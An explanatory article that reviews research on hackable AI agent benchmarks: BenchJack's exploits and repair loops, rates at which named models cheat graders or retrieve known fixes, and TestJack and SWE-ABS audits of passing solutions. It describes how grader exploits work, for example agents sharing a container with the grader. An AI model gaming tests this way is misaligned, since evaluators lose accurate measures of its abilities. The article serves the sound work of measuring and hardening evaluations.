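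| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 (99%) |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 (69%) |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 (8%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 (23%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 (95%) |
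| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 (6%) |

(These are the counts from the paper's detailed results. Its overview lists only 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench.)

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The high scores generally came from flaws in shared code, most often poor separation or trust in untrusted output. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how easily a system could cheat, because one flaw in the shared grader can be enough for a score of 100%, while dozens in individual tasks may barely change the score.

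At least two of the results seem to break the team's rules. On WebArena, the scripted stand-in for the AI system also answered for the judge model, and for some tasks a substitute website supplied the content the grader checks for. A model being tested would control neither the judge nor the website, so the reported 812 out of 812 is probably too high. The MLE-bench exploit depended on downloading public data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloads. The weakness is real, because a model with the same internet access could do this too, but the agent's check of its own exploit should have caught the violation.

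### Do AI systems use these shortcuts?

A perfect score for BenchJack doesn't mean that any published score is false. BenchJack can read the grader's code and is designed to find a way to cheat, while a model in a normal evaluation usually can't see that code and is told to do the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to devise.

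Zhong and colleagues tested a case between these two, in which models were told to cheat but couldn't see the grader. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 found a way to cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks by the same three models, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks.

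Newer models are better at this. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, also without seeing the grader, could cheat on 87% of a different set of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in at least one of three attempts.

Models that haven't been told to cheat vary widely in how often they do. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another benchmark. But when CAISI reviewed trials on 40 security challenges from the benchmark Cybench, it found that GPT-5 had used an online solution three times, o3 once and the other models never.

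Models may also use different shortcuts from the ones an auditor demonstrates. On SWE-bench Pro, BenchJack interfered with the grading, while Opus 4.8 Max looked up answers. Blocking one of these shortcuts could leave the other open.

### Repairing a benchmark and attacking it again

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack in a repair loop. A second coding agent read each successful exploit and changed the benchmark to block it, and BenchJack then attacked the new version.

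After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits had stopped working, but BenchJack soon found others. As the table shows, the repairs cut the number of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repairs mostly held where the design already kept the agent away from the files and results that the grader relied on. Where the agent and grader shared a container, the agent could usually get around the new checks. Moving the grader out of the container would fix this, but would require redesigning the benchmark.

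The team continued the loop on AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were still hackable, and BenchJack could no longer cheat on any task in OSWorld or WebArena. The paper describes this as a reduction from nearly 100%, although AgentBench started at 33%. The first repair had also worked best on these four benchmarks, so similar success on the other six seems unlikely without a redesign.

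#### Do honest solutions still pass?

A grader that rejects everything is impossible to cheat, so a repair is only useful if honest work still passes. Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether it does. One of their repairs to OSWorld gives an automatic zero on tasks where the AI system could alter the result that the grader expects, so even a system that does those tasks honestly fails them.

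Zhong and colleagues ran a similar loop on KernelBench, the benchmark of programs for graphics chips, and accepted each repair if the reference solution still passed. The repairs accidentally disabled a standard function that many honest solutions need, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use that function. The final grader blocked every attack in the test but also failed every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had passed 98% of the time before. After a model relaxed the two overly strict defences, the honest pass rate returned to 98% and the attacks still failed.

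On Terminal-Bench, the same team had a third agent, the solver, attempt the task honestly after each repair. The loop kept a repair only if the solver passed. The repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at cheating without hints from 39% to 17%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. Someone who compared scores from before and after the repairs could mistake that drop for a sign of a weaker model.

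#### Resisting a different attacker

In BenchJack's repair loop, Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks. A final score of zero therefore means that one auditor found no more attacks that worked, and another might find some. Zeng and colleagues tested their own loop more strictly by using a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs and stronger models for the final attacks.

They began by moving the grader into a separate container and passing it only the files that the task was supposed to produce. Luna then attacked and repaired each task for up to 15 rounds. Before accepting a repair, the loop reviewed the change, replayed known honest solutions and had a solver make a fresh attempt. These are Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

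| What Opus 5 was trying to do | Original | Grader separated | After the full loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat using publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat after seeing the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The honest pass rate barely changed, so the extra checks seem worthwhile. Without them, it fell to 71.2%.

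Separating the grader made the largest difference to cheating without help. When Opus 5 could see the grader's code, neither separation nor the repair loop reduced cheating much on its own. Its success rate at cheating was 96.1% with separation alone, 92.8% with the repair loop alone, and 63.1% with both.

The 63.1% is the closest comparison to BenchJack, which also reads the grader's code. The benchmarks are different, so a stronger attacker might not do as well on the repaired OSWorld and WebArena. But most attacks by a stronger, well-informed model still succeeded after 15 rounds of repair, and BenchJack's loop ran for only three. Later rounds also helped less, with the first two lowering the rate by 19 points and the other 13 lowering it by 14.

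Some tasks may be impossible to repair this way. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. A grader inside the container can't tell this apart from an ordinary deletion.

### Cost, human checking and maintainers' responses

The BenchJack paper doesn't give a cost per task or per benchmark. Wang and colleagues say only that an audit can be expensive for larger benchmarks. The exploit stage probably costs more than a static audit of the same benchmark, because it also runs the evaluation, often several times.

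The paper doesn't describe any human review of the 219 flaws either. The successful exploits confirm the flaws they used, but the rest are unconfirmed reports from the agent, which also chose their severities. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, manually checked the first 49 tasks in which their judge model had reported cheating and found no false positives. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7%.

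Wang and colleagues don't report how the maintainers of the ten benchmarks responded. The clearest sign of interest comes from the Terminal-Bench team. According to Zhong and colleagues, the team has an agent try to exploit each task once during auditing, and people then review what the agent did. Zeng and colleagues report that the official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of their loop for finding exploits.

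## TestJack: re-examining solutions that had passed

BenchJack can show that a grader accepts tasks that haven't been done, but not how many of models' passes in ordinary trials are undeserved. TestJack, which appeared in October 2026, checks the solutions that passed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *TESTJACK*) used it on 4,487 trials that had passed one of five programming benchmarks, and it refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). A trial counts as refuted when an agent produces a test that the trial's solution fails and the reference solution passes, and a second agent then agrees that the instruction calls for the behaviour being tested.

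ABA and the other task audits look for faulty tasks, which maintainers can repair or remove. TestJack gives a verdict on each trial, so if two systems passed the same task, one can keep its pass while the other loses it.

### What a test can fairly demand

Yao and colleagues assume that in a well-made task, three sets of behaviour fit inside each other:

```
checked by the official tests  ⊆  required by the instruction  ⊆  present in the reference solution
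```

The official tests check only part of what the instruction requires, so a solution can pass them and still be wrong. TestJack looks for passing solutions that fail the untested requirements. The reference solution meets every requirement, but it also contains choices that the instruction leaves open, such as the wording of an error message, and a solution that differs only in those choices is still correct.

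A test that demonstrates such a failure is called a witness test, and it has to meet three conditions:

- It checks something that the instruction requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The trial's solution fails it.

Suppose the instruction is to write a function, `median_minutes(trips)`, that returns the median of a list of trip lengths. This is the reference solution:

```
def median_minutes(trips):
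    if not trips:
        return 0
    return statistics.median(trips)
```

And this is the solution from a trial:

```
def median_minutes(trips):
    return trips[len(trips) // 2]
```

The only official test uses the list 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and expects 11. The trial's solution passes because the list happens to be in order, but it has the same bug as the first draft of the bicycle script, which took the middle row without sorting. An auditor might propose three new tests:

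| Proposed test | Reference | Trial | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `median_minutes([13, 9, 11]) == 11` | Passes | Fails (returns 9) | Witness test |
| `median_minutes([9, 10, 12, 13]) == 10` | Fails (returns 11) | Fails (returns 12) | Discard, because the expected answer is wrong |
| `median_minutes([]) == 0` | Passes | Fails (crashes) | Reject, because the instruction doesn't mention empty lists |

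An auditor that worked from the instruction alone could write the second test and be unable to notice the mistake. Such mistakes can be very common. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a model wrote extra tests for 11 weakly tested tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct solution. One of them expected a function to decode HTML when its job is to encode it.

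A judge model that read the tests without running them counted 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. After Rajan threw out the tests that the correct solution failed, only 3 tasks still counted. Letting the model try again raised the count to 9. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

An auditor that worked from the reference alone would accept the third test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025) built PatchDiff, which has a model write tests to distinguish a passing solution from the reference. It found a difference in 29.6% of the passing solutions from three agents. They inspected 77 of these solutions by hand and were certain that only 22 (28.6%) were wrong. Most differences from a reference solution are therefore not enough to show that a solution is wrong.

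### The audit agent and the reviewer

TestJack's audit agent is OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. It works inside the environment that the benchmark uses for grading, and takes five steps:

1. It makes three copies of the project: one with the trial's solution, one with the reference solution and one with neither. An official test that passes on the third copy is no evidence that a solution works.
2. It splits the instruction into small requirements that a test could check. For each one, it records whether the official tests cover it and whether the solution seems to meet it.
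3. It looks for likely faults. It measures which branches of the new code the official tests never run, and searches for signs of reward hacking. It also makes small deliberate changes to the code and sees which ones the tests fail to catch, a technique called mutation testing.
4. It writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on both solutions. The trial's solution must fail and the reference must pass.
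5. It writes a report with a verdict. For each fault, the report gives the cause, the part of the instruction that the solution violates, and the reason the official tests missed it.

The agent can write and run tests in up to three rounds per trial. If it can't produce a failing test for a suspicion, it has to downgrade the suspicion to a note.

The reviewer agent then labels each test valid, questionable or invalid. It must judge what the task requires from the instruction alone, so it can't defend a test by pointing out that the reference solution behaves that way. If the solution fails even one valid test, the trial is refuted.

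One refuted trial is from a SWE-Bench Pro task to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files. The instruction calls for a new database column to store the file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol added a matching field to the program but never created the column, so the program can't save the paths. The official test only checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`, which doesn't require a database. TestJack's witness test sets up a temporary database with the project's own code and checks for the column.

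Navidrome's existing tests also fail on this solution, but the benchmark doesn't run them. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, because it runs only the test files that the original programmer changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of passing solutions fail when tested against all of a project's test files. A benchmark's maintainers could catch those solutions without a language model.

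### A third of the passes

The corrected success rates in this table count every refuted trial as a failure:

| Benchmark | All trials | Passing | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Success rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
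| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the refuted trials. For the other four benchmarks combined, the share is 18.6%. The highest figure, for SWE-Marathon, comes from only two of that benchmark's 20 tasks, so it is weak evidence about the other 18. The team left out tasks that need GPUs or take extremely long.

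The DeepSWE result is the most surprising. The benchmark uses tasks and tests written from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with old pull requests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis switched its coding index from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE in June 2026 because some models had been copying solutions from the projects' histories.

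Part of the explanation may be that a solution has to meet every requirement. The audit agent's instructions say to expect 15 to 60 requirements per task. Suppose a task has 20, and a solution has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one. The chance that it breaks at least one is then 46%:

```
1 - 0.97^20 = 0.46
```

A refuted solution can therefore be nearly right. In a DeepSWE task about web cookies, the instruction allows secure cookies to be sent only over HTTPS, and one solution also sent them over encrypted WebSocket connections. In another task, because the official tests only compared sizes, a solution cut the end off a compressed file, which made it unreadable. Most programmers would consider the first a minor mistake and the second a fake solution, but both count equally as refuted. Yao and colleagues don't break the refuted trials down by severity.

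### The price of running code, and a cheaper version

The paper gives the cost of a cheaper version of TestJack, $4,037 for three of the benchmarks, and says that this is 84.6% less than the full audit. The cost of the full audit follows:

```
$4,037 / (1 - 0.846) = about $26,200
$26,200 / 2,931 passing trials = about $9 per trial
```

Audits that only read a task's files cost between a cent and about a dollar per task. The $9 estimate covers only model fees, not the computers that run the containers. Nearly all of the trials behind it are from DeepSWE, so shorter tasks may cost less.

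In the cheaper version, before seeing any trial, an agent compares the task's instruction with the official tests and writes tests for requirements they don't cover. TestJack then picks a random trial that still passes, audits it in full, and runs any witness tests from that audit on all the other trials of the same task. It does this up to three times per task. Once an audit has found a fault, checking another solution for the same fault takes only one run of the test.

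On the cookie task, 42 solutions had passed the official tests. The first stage produced nine new tests, two of which rejected 11 solutions between them. Three audits then produced four more tests, which rejected another 13 solutions. One of these four tests came from a solution that lost the "secure" setting when it imported cookies from an older format. The official tests covered importing and secure cookies separately, but not together.

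The cheaper version has a recall of 72.4% and a precision of 49.2%. Both figures measure agreement with the full audit, not with people. They imply roughly these counts for the 2,931 passing trials:

| | Full audit refutes | Full audit doesn't refute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheaper version refutes** | 916 | 947 |
| **Cheaper version doesn't refute** | 349 | 719 |

The 947 trials that only the cheaper version refuted also cast doubt on the full audit. Most failed a witness test from another trial's audit, so the reviewer had accepted the test and the reference solution had passed it. By the paper's definition, any solution that fails such a test violates the task. So either the full audit missed hundreds of faulty solutions, or the reviewer accepted tests that require more than the task does.

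Yao and colleagues favour the second explanation and mainly blame ambiguous instructions. In the full audit, a bad test can affect only the trial it was written for, while the cheaper version applies it to every trial of the task. That's plausible, but the full audit uses the same reviewer, so some of its refutations presumably rest on equally bad tests. If all 947 refutations are sound, about 75% of the passes on these three benchmarks are undeserved.

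### SWE-ABS: adding tests before seeing any trial

A benchmark's maintainers could also strengthen the tests once instead of examining individual trials. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automated this in two stages. A model first writes extra tests based on the issue, the reference solution and the official tests. It loosens any that depend on details of the reference solution, then adds tests for related lines of code that no test has run yet.

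In the second stage, a model writes slightly altered versions of the reference solution, called mutants, that still pass the official tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is wrong. SWE-ABS then adds a test to catch any wrong mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any new test that a correct mutant fails.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing solutions from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

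Those numbers reflect tests that had been repaired by hand. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks still enforced details of the reference solution. For example, one task was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest. The reference solution happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to do the same. Excluding these 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected solutions to 1,683. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct solutions that the tests reject.

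Even the paper's main example is debatable. Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The new test uses a number as the password, and 25 solutions fail because they don't convert it. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. If nearly every agent omits the same step, it may not have been an obvious requirement.

Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on the three benchmarks where they had tried their cheaper version, using the same model:

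| Method | Trials refuted | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-ABS | 248 | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| TestJack, first stage only | 345 | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| TestJack, cheaper version | 1,863 | 72.4% | 49.2% |

The comparison favours TestJack, because the full TestJack audit serves as the answer key. But TestJack's own first stage, which like SWE-ABS doesn't use any trials, also does badly. This suggests that the advantage comes from looking at real solutions. For example, an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing for a lost "secure" setting without having seen a program that loses it.

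The extra effort could also account for some of the gain. The cheaper version costs about $32 per task, much of it for the three full audits. A fairer comparison would give an agent the same budget to write tests without showing it any solutions.

Yao and colleagues also argue that SWE-ABS penalises solutions for harmless differences from the reference. The precision figures don't support this, since SWE-ABS matches the full audit as often as the cheaper TestJack does.

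SWE-ABS is much cheaper for a benchmark that many developers use. It costs $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for all of SWE-bench Verified, and anyone can run the finished tests on later models. At $9 per trial, a full TestJack audit of a model that passes 400 of the 500 tasks would cost $3,600, and auditing the next model would cost about as much again. The cheaper version of TestJack is a compromise, because developers can also run its witness tests on new models.

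### Unclear instructions and faulty references

TestJack has a rule for requirements that the instruction only implies. If the audit agent can quote a passage that states the requirement, every solution that breaks it is at fault. If it can't, and more than half of the models with passing trials skip the requirement in most of those trials, TestJack treats the instruction as at fault and doesn't refute any solution for skipping the requirement.

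When the team applied this rule to the tests from the cheaper version, it found ambiguous instructions in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, 3 of the 13 SkillsBench tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks. In one DeepSWE task, a text display needs a flag called `is_following_end`, but the instruction doesn't define what the flag means when automatic scrolling is off, which one more sentence would have settled. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, but all 30 passing solutions set it to true and failed a witness test.

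A majority vote is a crude way to decide what an instruction means. If three of six models skip an implied requirement, TestJack refutes their solutions because they aren't a majority. If a seventh model then skips it too, the requirement counts as ambiguous and the earlier refutations no longer stand, although neither the task nor the solutions have changed. Yao and colleagues also point out that models may skip a clear requirement because their training never rewarded behaviour that no test checks.

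The rule also can't help if the three sets of behaviour aren't nested. In a SWE-Bench Pro task that The Decoder describes, the instruction calls for one space but the official test expects two. A solution that follows the instruction fails, and TestJack doesn't examine it because only passing trials are audited. A solution with two spaces passes, but if the audit agent wrote a correct test for one space, the reference solution would fail it and TestJack would discard the test.

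The bicycle task's hidden filter would go undetected in the same way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that TestJack can't handle such tasks and that someone has to repair them first. But OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks have tests that reject valid work. The corrected success rate of 36.4% on that benchmark excludes undeserved passes but still counts rejected valid solutions as failures, so it isn't a good estimate of how often the model's work was correct.

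### Who checked the auditor?

GPT-5.5 audited the solutions on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, every trial came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Models from the same developer may misread an instruction in the same way, in which case the auditor would accept the mistake. The other three benchmarks include solutions by Claude and Gemini models, but the paper doesn't compare refutation rates between developers, which might have revealed a bias. Repeating part of the audit with a Claude model would be a simple check.

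The appendices contain detailed case studies but no human check of a random sample of the refutations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a refutation is only as reliable as the agents' reading of the instruction. Even for one of the showcase refutations, they concede that a reader could take the instruction's wording to permit part of what the refuted solution does. The task is to count the notes that couldn't be moved in a library database. The solution, by GPT-5.6 Sol, always reports exactly one failure, and the instruction's example also mentions "one failure". Two other witness tests are stronger evidence against the solution.

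Other studies of SWE-bench Verified give very different shares of undeserved passes:

| Study | Solutions | Share of passes rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yao and colleagues | 805, all by GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing solutions from three agents | About 11%, estimated from a sample |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% |

The solutions differ, so the shares needn't match. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the other systems and may make fewer mistakes. It may also have memorized some of the original fixes, as OpenAI found GPT-5.2 had, and a memorized fix would pass almost any test based on the reference.

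The research organisation METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them, so METR adjusted its results for how strict the maintainers were.

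The maintainers used broader criteria than TestJack, because they could reject working code for poor style. But they rejected some solutions because the code didn't fix the problem, and a witness test should catch those. Running TestJack on the same 296 solutions would show how often its results match the decisions of people who know the projects. Until someone does this, the share of false refutations is unknown. If one refutation in five were wrong, the overall share of undeserved passes that TestJack found would fall from 34.4% to 27.5%.
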